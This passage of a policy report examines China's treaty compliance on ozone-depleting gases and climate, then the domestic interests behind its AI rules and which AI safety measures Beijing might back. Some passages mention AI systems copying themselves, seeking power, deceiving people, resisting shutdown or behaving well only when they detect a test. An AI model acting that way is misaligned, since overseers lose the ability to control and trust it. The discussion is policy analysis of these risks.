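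Hidden workshops could explain the CFC-11 emissions, but they are a poor explanation for the HFC-23 emissions. China reported on only 23 facilities in 2023, so inspectors know where to go. The ban may give managers a reason to conceal problems, although nobody has shown that they do. Stopping production when an incinerator breaks down could cost far more than running the incinerator.

The treaty is also vague, requiring countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". Megumi Seki, the head of the treaty's secretariat, told Inside Climate News that neither the treaty nor its members' decisions define the phrase. China might therefore not clearly break the agreement by leaving far more gas undestroyed than the best incinerators would, but inaccurate reports would be a plainer violation.

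The contrast with the Kyoto years suggests that money and verification mattered together. After the credits ended, payments continued for a time, but outside audits stopped. The Chinese subsidy could have rewarded a factory for overstating how much it destroyed, though there is no direct evidence of fraud.

### What continued when Washington left Paris

The United States twice abandoned its own climate promise, which had been one of the original reasons for China's. President Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and it left in November 2020. Joe Biden brought it back in early in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. If China had promised to peak its emissions mainly in exchange for the American target of 2014, it should have relaxed that promise when the United States withdrew.

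China stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States withdrew. In September 2020, weeks before the first American withdrawal took effect, Xi told the United Nations that China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak before 2030, rather than around 2030, and for carbon neutrality by 2060. In September 2025, after Trump ordered a second withdrawal, China issued its first target for an absolute cut in greenhouse gases. China therefore did not need an American commitment to stay in the agreement, although the joint announcement with Obama may have helped in 2014.

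Domestic gains are one explanation for why China stayed in these agreements, but concern for its reputation would also have kept it in. ERR's *Analüüs* (2025), an Estonian broadcaster's version of a Reuters report, says that the American retreat gave China an opening to play a larger role in climate diplomacy. A government that mainly wanted to impress foreigners should have put its greatest effort into the pledge, but China did roughly the reverse. The European Union's climate commissioner called China's 2025 target disappointing, while Chinese companies were building solar power far faster than any promise required.

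### Solar panels, electric cars and coal plants

By the early 2020s Chinese factories made more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and by 2024 they made about 70 per cent of its electric cars. China exported 1.06 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) of electric cars, lithium batteries and solar products in 2023, according to customs figures. It had promised to reach 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and did so in 2024. Provincial governments wanted the factories for jobs and tax revenue, and manufacturers that could make more than they could sell needed a large home market.

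These industries would suffer if other countries stopped cutting emissions, which gives China a commercial interest in preserving the Paris Agreement. They would have some value even without global warming, because panels and batteries also reduce the need for imported fuel. The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed how valuable that reduction can be. Oil use in Chinese transport fell by 9 per cent in the third quarter, and Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026) quotes the analyst Lauri Myllyvirta as saying the shock had accelerated the move to electric vehicles.

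But China kept building coal plants. Late in 2014 the central government gave provinces the power to approve them, and approvals jumped the following year. A provincial government gains investment, construction work and a power supply it controls, while most of the damage from the plant's carbon dioxide occurs elsewhere. The central government later halted or delayed many of the projects.

The central government gave the second wave more support. Xi promised in April 2021 to strictly control new coal power, but electricity shortages that autumn made reliable supply more urgent, and approvals rose again. Companies began building about 95 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2024, the most since 2015. That year the government also began paying coal plants for being available, whether or not they ran.

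Emissions from coal power can fall even as capacity grows, if plants run for fewer hours. For example, 100 gigawatts running for 5,000 hours a year produces 500 terawatt-hours, while 110 gigawatts running for 4,400 hours produces 484 terawatt-hours, about 3 per cent less. Something like this happened in 2026. Coal power output fell by 3.3 per cent in the third quarter, and in the first half of the year coal supplied less than half of China's electricity for the first time, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*. But owners of idle plants have an interest in running them more, and provinces that depend on those plants have reason to help.

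### The 2035 pledge and emissions so far

China has newly pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. If the peak came in 2025, this requires an average cut of only 0.7 to 1 per cent a year. China has not yet declared the peak level, and a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. For example, the target would be 90 to 93 units if emissions peaked at 100, but 93.6 to 96.7 if they first rose to 104. In AFP's *China emissions flat in third quarter as solar surges* (2025), Myllyvirta says policymakers left room for several more years of emissions growth.

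Myllyvirta, of the think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimated the carbon dioxide emissions below. *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) gives the estimates for 2025, and *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Carbon Brief, 2026) gives those for early 2026. News agencies reported the other estimates.

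| Period | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Up 0.8% |
| 2025 | Down 0.3% |
| January to March 2026 | Up 2% |
| April to June 2026 | Down |
| July to September 2026 | Down 3.1% |
| January to September 2026 | Down 0.5% |

Emissions have been roughly level since March 2024, in large part because of clean energy. ERR reports that electricity demand rose by 6.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and that wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power met about 90 per cent of the increase. But some of the causes had nothing to do with climate or clean-air policy. A construction slump reduced cement and steel output, and the 2026 oil shock cut transport fuel use. Myllyvirta expects oil use to rebound somewhat if prices fall.

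Other industries pushed emissions up. China's plastics output grew by 12 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, partly because of food delivery and online shopping. The trade war with the United States encouraged Chinese companies to make more polyethylene at home. The government had also urged refineries to switch to making chemicals as electric cars reduced demand for petrol. This protected the refineries but slowed the fall in oil emissions.

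The rise at the start of 2026 had yet another cause, an increase in wasted wind and solar power. Building panels adds to a province's industrial output, but the panels reduce emissions only if the grid takes their electricity. So the manufacturers' interests help to explain why China built so much capacity, but they explain much less about whether it replaced coal plants.

China's record on its older promises is also uneven. In late 2025 it was on track to miss its target for cutting carbon intensity between 2020 and 2025, according to Vote Earth Now's *China’s CO2 emissions have been flat or falling for past 18 months*, which reposts a press report. Slower progress earlier in the period had put the target at risk. If China missed it, it would have to cut faster to reach the 65 per cent reduction it has promised by 2030. The recent plateau in emissions helps, because if emissions stay level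 while the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, intensity falls by almost 5 per cent a year, more than the average rate the Paris pledge required in 2015.

### National gains and local costs

Counting gains for China as a whole hides who has to act on each promise.

| Required change | Who has to make it | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using CFC-11 | Small foam makers | Safety from punishment |
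| Destroy HFC-23 | Owners of a few large plants | Little since the carbon credits ended |
| Build wind and solar power | Manufacturers, developers and provinces | Sales, jobs and tax revenue |
| Burn less coal | Provinces and power companies | Cleaner air, but less income from coal |

A firm or province is likely to comply when

g + pF > c

where g is its own gain from complying, c is its cost, p is the chance that someone will catch it if it breaks the rules, and F is the penalty. For a solar manufacturer asked to expand, g is larger than c, so inspections are unnecessary. For a foam maker, g is close to zero and compliance depends on pF. If the legal chemical costs an extra 100,000 yuan a year and the fine is 500,000, the owner saves money by cheating unless the annual chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a strict ban can fail when inspectors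 rarely visit.

Small firms are sometimes less of an obstacle to compliance than large plants, which emit HFC-23, or provincial governments, which approved many of the coal projects. The central government does not always want strict compliance either, as its support for coal after the power shortages shows. Domestic gains kept China building clean energy after the United States left the Paris Agreement, but they did not stop foam makers from using CFC-11 or chemical plants from reporting less HFC-23 than scientists found in the air.

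### What outside measurement added

In both ozone cases, the first sign of trouble came from air measurements, not government reports. The Multilateral Fund could check only the production that officials knew about, but the stations at Gosan and Hateruma could operate without China's permission or data. They gave other governments, and Beijing itself, a way to learn that Chinese companies were breaking the rules, which domestic interest could not provide.

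The stations could trace emissions to a few provinces but not to a factory. They made Beijing more likely to look for offenders, but inspectors still had to find them. With CFC-11, campaigners visited foam makers and the authorities closed illegal plants. With HFC-23, the government knows where the plants are, yet several years of similar evidence have not closed the gap between reported and measured emissions. Measurement seems to have worked best when the violation was clear and the central government had no reason to shield the people responsible.

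Atmospheric monitoring also has limited coverage. The University of Bristol reports that the CFC-11 findings led the treaty's members to take steps towards more monitoring in important regions. But regional measurements still accounted for only 43 per cent of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023, so a company in an unmonitored country runs less risk of detection than one in Shandong.

Carbon dioxide is harder to check in this way. CFC-11 has no natural source, so a spike in air blowing from a province means somebody there released it. Forests, soils and oceans exchange enormous amounts of carbon dioxide with the air, so a change of 1 or 2 per cent in one country's emissions is difficult to detect from a monitoring station. Myllyvirta's estimates rely on official Chinese statistics, supplemented by commercial data. Those statistics have been wrong before, as China's 2015 revision of its coal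 use showed, and similar errors could make his estimates wrong too. The 2015 revision was larger than a cut of 7 per cent over ten years would be.

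## The domestic interests behind China's AI rules, 2017 to 2026

No treaty obliges China to regulate AI, and China did not write its AI rules in return for foreign money or market access. The rules therefore show which dangers the government will act on for its own reasons. But many official documents on AI are plans or guidance that companies can ignore without penalty, so a document's legal force matters as much as its content.

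| Interest | Main documents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022), deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and content labels (September 2025) | Binding on companies |
| Protection of companion chatbot users | Rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Binding on companies |
| Jobs and social stability | State Council guidelines on AI and employment (October 2026) | Instructions to officials, mostly encouragement for companies |
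| Growth | AI+ plan (August 2025), 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | Goals for government |
| Security of AI agents | Industry ministry warning (February 2026) | Advice |
| Loss of control and weapons misuse | AI safety frameworks (September 2024 and September 2025) | Voluntary guidance |

The dates for binding rules are when they took effect.

### Rules on content

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, wrote most of the binding rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the first of them to the Communist Party's fear of losing control over what people see. Algorithms were choosing news, entertainment and shopping for hundreds of millions of users, and personalised feeds could push aside the stories officials wanted at the top. The 2022 rules required companies to register their algorithms and let users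 switch off recommendations. They also required platforms to spread "positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. The deepfake rules added real-name registration and labels for synthetic media.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder.

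TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, turned the regulation into tests. Its requirements of February 2024 told companies to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company then had to test its model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions that it was not supposed to answer. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, on subjects such as China's political system and culture, so companies could not pass by making their chatbots avoid politics altogether.

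The CAC also sent its own teams to check how models handled politically sensitive questions. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the agency in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions.

The labelling rules require a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden tag in the file. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, says the idea first appeared in a 2021 regulation, which officials barely enforced. Over the next four years, they refined it into detailed instructions for companies. A vague sentence in a Chinese AI document can therefore become a real duty, although many such sentences never do.

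The companion chatbot rules protect users from psychological harm. A draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, look for signs of emotional dependence, and have a human employee take over if a user threatened suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that, as the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents, so the rules were already affecting products.

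Officials have been slower to impose duties on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or phone. In early 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install an agent called OpenClaw on their phones, according to Asterisk, an American magazine. Two official warnings about such tools carried no penalties. In February the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, and an article in the official Science and Technology Daily told companies not to exaggerate what such tools could do or ignore their security risks.

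### Swings between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan attribute the changes in China's AI policy to the state of its economy and its confidence in its own technology. Leaders who feel behind treat AI mainly as a source of growth and loosen the rules, but they tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Ministry of Science and Technology |
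| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines for technology companies, controls on algorithms | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules, more support | CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission |
| From early 2025 | Confident again | Weak | Unsettled | Unclear |

The account fits the softening of the generative AI rules well. China's leaders had good reason to let its companies catch up, because ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and American limits on chip exports seemed to threaten the whole industry.

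But four periods are a weak test of an explanation with two causes. In the second and third periods, confidence and the economy rose and fell together, so either alone might have driven policy. The first period is more useful because growth was healthy while leaders still thought China was behind, and they imposed few rules. This suggests that confidence matters more, although there was also less AI in use to regulate.

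The opposite combination occurred in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones while the economy remained weak. If confidence matters more than economic weakness, controls should have tightened. China did adopt the labelling and companion chatbot rules, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly gave up their passports because they might know state secrets. But the government also launched its most ambitious plan to spread AI through the economy. It seems to have tightened particular controls but been unwilling to let them slow growth.

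After ChatGPT's release, China's leaders decided that a content regulator should not run AI policy alone. In 2023 or 2024, according to Sheehan, they gave the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) the job of coordinating it. He thinks the most likely arrangement is a small committee of agencies led by an NDRC official, but he isn't sure. The NDRC was the second of seven agencies to sign the generative AI regulation, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of influence in the Chinese system.

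Under this arrangement, the NDRC has to promote a technology that may raise output and also deal with the workers it displaces. Over ozone, the ministries had disagreed with each other about costs and exports. Sheehan repeats what he calls a rumour that He Lifeng, the vice-premier who led the commission until 2023, became worried about jobs and ordered a study. Meanwhile, the CAC had become more helpful to companies.

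The growth interest is the easiest to document. In the AI+ plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council directs officials to encourage the use of AI in almost every industry. The plan's Chinese text sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a wider set of tools, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and a national network to share computing power. It contrasts American talk of a race to artificial general intelligence with Beijing's interest in industrial uses.

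Local governments have their own reasons to join in. Liaoning province, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials there and elsewhere can attract investment and show their superiors that they are carrying out a national priority.

The targets may be too ambitious. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, notes that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. He argues that food delivery apps already worked when investors paid to expand them, but AI may need years of development before a hospital can rely on it. Still, by the end of 2025 more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted some AI, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*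 (2026). That was enough adoption to make the effect on jobs a practical question.

### How job losses became a concern

Sheehan has twice asked roughly 12 influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. In early 2024, the effect on jobs came sixth. In early 2026, it came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

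He calls the surveys very unscientific. The samples were tiny, the choice of participants may have biased the results, and people may not have ranked the risks as they privately saw them. Replacing three people who put jobs last with three who put them first would also raise the average position of jobs by 1.5 places, even if nobody changed their mind. A ranking cannot show whether people had become more worried about jobs or less worried about other things. The surveys are mainly useful because official documents changed in the same direction.

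China's income per person multiplied 25 times between 1980 and 2020. Sheehan thinks officials were less concerned earlier because they expected AI to follow the same pattern, with growth making up for the jobs it destroyed. Asterisk reports that, despite China's growth, more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The government set up re-employment centres and paid allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived. In one case an official stole the subsidies of 556 workers.

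Asterisk also uses this history to question polls in which Chinese people seem unusually enthusiastic about AI. In one poll, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. People who learned in the 1990s that nobody would help them if they fell behind may rush to adopt a new technology out of fear. A survey that asks only whether AI is beneficial cannot distinguish that fear from enthusiasm.

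Several of Sheehan's contacts independently told him that a dispute in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. Baidu began expanding its driverless taxi service there in 2024. In late June, a taxi company published a letter about falling incomes, accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter concerned ride-hailing apps, but the passages on robotaxis spread online. About two weeks later, a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian escaped serious injury, but the argument about jobs became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

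One contact told Sheehan that drivers had also organised a kind of strike, ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. Sheehan found no record of it, which may mean that censors removed the evidence or that the story is false. A strike would explain why such a small incident had such a large effect, because the Party watches closely for collective action over economic grievances.

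Even without the strike, the online anger is the kind of evidence that Weiss and Wallace's theory needs, because it shows that people had linked AI to their livelihoods before the government changed its policy. But the dispute cannot have been the only cause. Wages and hiring had been disappointing since the COVID-19 lockdowns ended, and drivers' complaints might have attracted much less attention in a strong labour market.

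### What the government did about jobs

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June to July 2024 | Wuhan residents and drivers argue over robotaxis |
| September 2024 | The first AI safety framework mentions employment in vague terms |
| August 2025 | The AI+ plan calls for employment risk assessments |
| September 2025 | The second framework warns of falling demand for labour |
| Late 2025 | A national standard includes guidance on assessing the effects of generative AI on jobs |
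| January 2026 | The labour ministry promises a policy document |
| March 2026 | The 15th Five-Year Plan includes AI's effect on employment |
| October 2026 | The State Council's General Office issues its guidelines |

The wording changed a lot between the two frameworks. The first said AI was speeding up the restructuring of traditional industries and changing traditional views on employment, which could have been good news. The second warned that labour was losing value compared with capital, technology and data, causing "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first framework came out two months after the Wuhan dispute, so either the drafters had nearly finished when the dispute happened or official concern grew more slowly than Sheehan's contacts remember.

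At first, "employment risk assessments" seemed an empty phrase. A national standard a few months later showed that officials meant to develop the idea, but it was general and voluntary. In January the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs (Hunan provincial government, *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). Chen (2026) noted in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* that the Five-Year Plan was subdued about a successful industry. The employment plan for 2026 to 2030 went further and made avoiding mass unemployment a minimum requirement for policy.

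Li Zhong, a vice-minister of human resources and social security, announced the initiative at a press conference on 10 October, according to *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* dates the guidelines to 16 October, a week before the government published them. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18 per cent in September, compared with 5.2 per cent for the whole urban workforce.

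The guidelines contain 18 tasks. Officials should introduce AI first in dangerous jobs and where workers are scarce, and be cautious about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt it. They must add AI to their plans for responding to mass unemployment. Companies that adopt AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers early and help them move to other jobs. The government encourages this period but does not require it (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*).

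When an AI project needs official approval to enter a market and could seriously affect jobs, reviewers must now assess that risk along with the rest of the application. For other projects, officials should do so as circumstances allow. A robotaxi operator applying for a licence would probably face an assessment, whereas an insurance company replacing clerks with a chatbot might not. Local officials may also hesitate to find serious risks in projects that help them meet their AI targets.

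An arbitration case in Beijing gives workers more direct protection. Chinese labour law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances has made it unworkable. The arbitrator ruled that replacing an employee with AI does not qualify, because adopting AI is the company's own choice. Beijing's labour bureau publicised the ruling, and the state news agency Xinhua defended it in a commentary. One case does not settle the law nationwide. Sheehan suspects the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow layoffs and buy time.

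More generous help is less likely. Xi Jinping warned in 2021 that high welfare payments encourage idleness, and the official response relies heavily on retraining. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai recommends better welfare and changes to the household registration system, which ties access to many public services to a person's registered home. In a 2025 article on AI and employment, Cai argues that new jobs may be fewer than those AI destroys and may arrive later. He wants policy to steer developers away from inventions meant mainly to replace workers, because there are other ways to raise productivity.

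Some official advice is about public anxiety more than jobs. Science and Technology Daily argued that fear of technology must be "controllable", and People's Daily assured readers that AI was not taking their livelihoods. An economist at Renmin University told Beijing Daily that the guidelines aimed to prevent a large short-term shock, but that there was no need to magnify people's worries. Leaders who want stability can protect workers, or they can take the easier route of discouraging alarming stories.

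The government has not chosen between protecting jobs and adopting AI rapidly. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) cites a researcher at an NDRC institute who wants to regulate job losses that bring no matching benefit to society. In November an NDRC official called AI's effect on employment a priority for the next five years, according to a China Daily report relayed by Elbalad News. In the same report, a Peking University economist said the government used to let technology advance and leave the labour market to adjust, but now intended to coordinate the two from the start. Yet under the first group of tasks in the guidelines, officials are to press on with AI+. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, suggests that China may be the first country to face the labour-market effects of such rapid adoption.

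China's response to AI's effect on jobs fits the domestic explanation well. Concern at home rose, official language became stronger, and a policy document followed, with no sign that foreign governments had asked for it. But the case concerns rules that China can make alone. It shows that a domestic interest can put an AI risk on the government's agenda within about two years. That is easier than getting China to accept an international commitment.

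### Loss of control and weapons misuse

Job losses would matter to China's leaders even if AI posed no danger to other countries. Loss of control is closer to the shared threats in the earlier cases, because a system that escapes its operators in one country could cause damage in others. So could a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

China's official texts have mentioned both dangers since at least 2024. TC260's first AI safety framework, published that September, warned that future systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources, seek power and try to take control from humans. It also warned that AI could help people without expertise design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second framework gave these dangers more attention and added preventing loss of control to its principles.

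Neither framework imposes duties or penalties. In its testing requirements of February 2024, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test for them. The numerical thresholds applied to the 31 content risks. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent might fail under the headings for terrorism or illegal content, but companies did not have to measure how much it could help a determined attacker.

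Statements by China's top leaders are harder to interpret. The Party's plenum of July 2024 called for a system to supervise AI safety. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Singer and Sheehan note that AI safety in China had largely meant control of content until about 2023. Xi's remarks could refer to rogue AI, political dissent, cyberattacks or all three. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls on the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and supervision, but doesn't specify what developers should do about loss of control.

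The frameworks may matter later if their warnings about loss of control lead to detailed rules, as the first provision on content labels did. But labels helped the CAC do work it already wanted to do, and no Chinese agency has shown a comparable interest in testing whether a model would resist shutdown.

Sheehan's surveys suggest that catastrophic risk was not the Chinese policy community's main worry. It was among the survey options, and in 2026 it ranked well behind misinformation and jobs. Some of his contacts may have changed their minds since. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some influential Chinese policy experts have privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing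 down.

The official reaction was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as a Cold War script. But Amodei had also asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that the criticism overwhelmingly concerned how he and others talked about China. Little of it addressed slowing down. The reaction is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous Chinese officials think AI is. The same weekend, the minister of state security published an article about AI as a field of great-power rivalry, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Washington Post. The article is a clearer sign of the security establishment's priorities, though the minister may also fear the technology itself.

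### Scientists and companies

Several leading Chinese scientists have been much more direct. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined foreign scientists in Beijing to propose limits that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. That May, Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, who has led a government expert committee on AI governance, helped write an article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

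The first framework, published four months later, contained very similar warnings about self-copying and power-seeking. The timing fits the idea that scientists persuaded officials to take the danger seriously, and Singer and Sheehan say some of the experts raising it had close ties to government. But the drafters could also have taken the language from policy documents published abroad. Like Tang Xiaoyan before the ozone talks, the AI scientists may have helped put a danger on the agenda, but they have not yet changed what companies must do.

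Chinese institutions have also begun to organise around AI safety. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those international companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025 a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in other countries. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

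In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. It concluded that none had crossed its most serious thresholds, although some had reached a level that called for precautions. These tests are better evidence of concern than a speech, because the researchers had to build them for behaviour that the content rules did not cover. But the laboratory ran them voluntarily, and companies did not have to pass them to release a model.

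DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal Nature that September, eight months after the model's release. Its tests covered harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards. These overlap with the content rules, which already require chatbots operating in China to refuse forbidden questions. A test for self-copying would be more revealing, because passing it would not help the company comply with those rules.

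## Which AI safety measures those interests could support

China's internet regulator tests chatbots because it wants to control what they tell Chinese users, and China's labour officials worry that AI could lead workers to protest. Other governments would want different things from an AI safety agreement, such as warnings of accidents or limits on the most dangerous models. As with smog and disease, a gain counts as a co-benefit here only if China would want it even without the global danger.

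The ratings in this table are analysis. No Chinese agency has published such a list, and the evidence for several rows is thin.

| Measure | Who in China gains | Who pays | Would domestic gain alone carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The internet regulator, which already runs them | Developers, through delay | Yes for content, only partly for dangerous abilities |
| Agent security | Users, businesses, state security | Companies that make agents | Yes, where it protects Chinese systems |
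| Incident reporting | The central government | Companies and officials who would take the blame | Yes inside China, no for telling other governments |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Health and security agencies | Developers, especially of open models | No, but a little concern might be enough |
| Loss-of-control research | Research institutes, firms that need reliable products | Laboratories short of computing power | A modest amount |
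| Limits on open-weight release | Censors and security agencies | Developers and firms that use free models | No |
| Outside verification | A few firms seeking foreign customers' trust | Developers and the security services | No |
| A slowdown | Few people directly | AI companies, local governments, economic planners | No |

### Tests, agents and incident reports

Pre-release testing is the furthest along, because most new public-facing models already have to pass such tests, according to Kyle Chan's opinion article *China is scared of AI*. The regulator therefore has the staff, the procedures and the power to hold a model back. Adding questions about pathogens to the existing tests would cost much less than creating new ones, just as the scrubbers China had installed against acid rain made the mercury treaty cheaper to join. Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a general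 AI law, which could make such questions compulsory.

The scrubbers, however, removed mercury whether or not anybody intended it. A test of political answers does not show whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so somebody has to design a separate test and insist on it, which would not help the regulator with its main job. The existing tests also cover only models offered to the public, so a company could use a more dangerous model internally to help build its successor.

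Agent security has stronger backing. Besides the OpenClaw warnings, Chan describes how Chinese officials soon understood the national security implications of Mythos, a model with much better cyberattack abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. Making agents secure would require developers to restrict what they can do without the user's approval, which might make them slower and less convenient. Chen's ministry has enough influence to push for these restrictions without foreign encouragement.

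This interest mainly covers attacks on China. An agent built in Hangzhou that broke into a hospital in Ohio would do China much less harm, unless the United States retaliated. Some precautions would help in both cases, since an agent that exceeds its instructions causes problems for its owner wherever it acts. But China could also secure its own networks without stopping its agents from attacking foreign ones.

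Beijing and Chinese AI companies would also have different interests in incident reporting. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory reporting, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. Beijing would benefit from knowing what had gone wrong inside its companies, as it benefited from the online disease reports it introduced after SARS. A company that reported an incident would risk its reputation and perhaps its product, so it would have the same reason to keep quiet as an official with an outbreak in his city.

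Telling Washington about an AI accident could bring a different benefit by keeping the accident from being mistaken for an attack. For example, a company's agents might enter another country's power grid by accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. China has a strong reason to avoid a war over a software fault, but that reason comes from the shared danger, so it belongs with threat recognition. It also applies only to accidents that the other side is likely to notice. Beijing would have little reason to report a near miss inside a Chinese laboratory, even though foreign governments would want to hear about it.

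### Biological safeguards and research on control

Developers can train a model to refuse to answer questions about making pathogens, or remove the relevant material from its training data. No Chinese industry would earn anything from these measures. They would protect people in China from an engineered disease, but that benefit comes from reducing the shared threat itself.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers would lose little by making it refuse to help grow a dangerous virus. Hardly any customers need that help, and the content rules already make companies build refusals. A modest fear of the danger could therefore be enough for China to support this measure, without any domestic co-benefit. The burden is greater for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, because users can retrain them to answer questions they used to refuse. The developer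 would then have to remove the dangerous knowledge during training or withhold the model, and withholding it would meet much stronger opposition.

Institutes could support research on loss of control because they could use it to ask for money and staff, as the environment agency did with the ozone programme. Companies could support it because they want agents that reliably do what customers ask. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He would aim any restrictions at systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He also said that "development is paramount". Someone with these views could support the research, and even a narrow rule on self-modifying systems, while opposing anything that slowed the industry as a whole.

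Companies acting on commercial interest would probably fund too little of this work. A customer notices when an agent books the wrong flight, but not when a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. Research on the second problem brings in sales only if customers already fear it. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, so experiments on controlling AI compete with training for them. Chan reports that Chinese companies think AI that might improve itself beyond human control is technologically distant, partly because their own progress is slower. They will therefore spend less on preventing that danger now than they would if they expected it soon.

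### Open weights and inspection

Chinese censors might welcome limits on open-weight models, because a model on a private computer has no registered user and no company filtering its answers. Chinese developers would resist, because free models help them win users abroad without supplying all the computing power themselves. Chinese factories and hospitals can also adopt these models cheaply.

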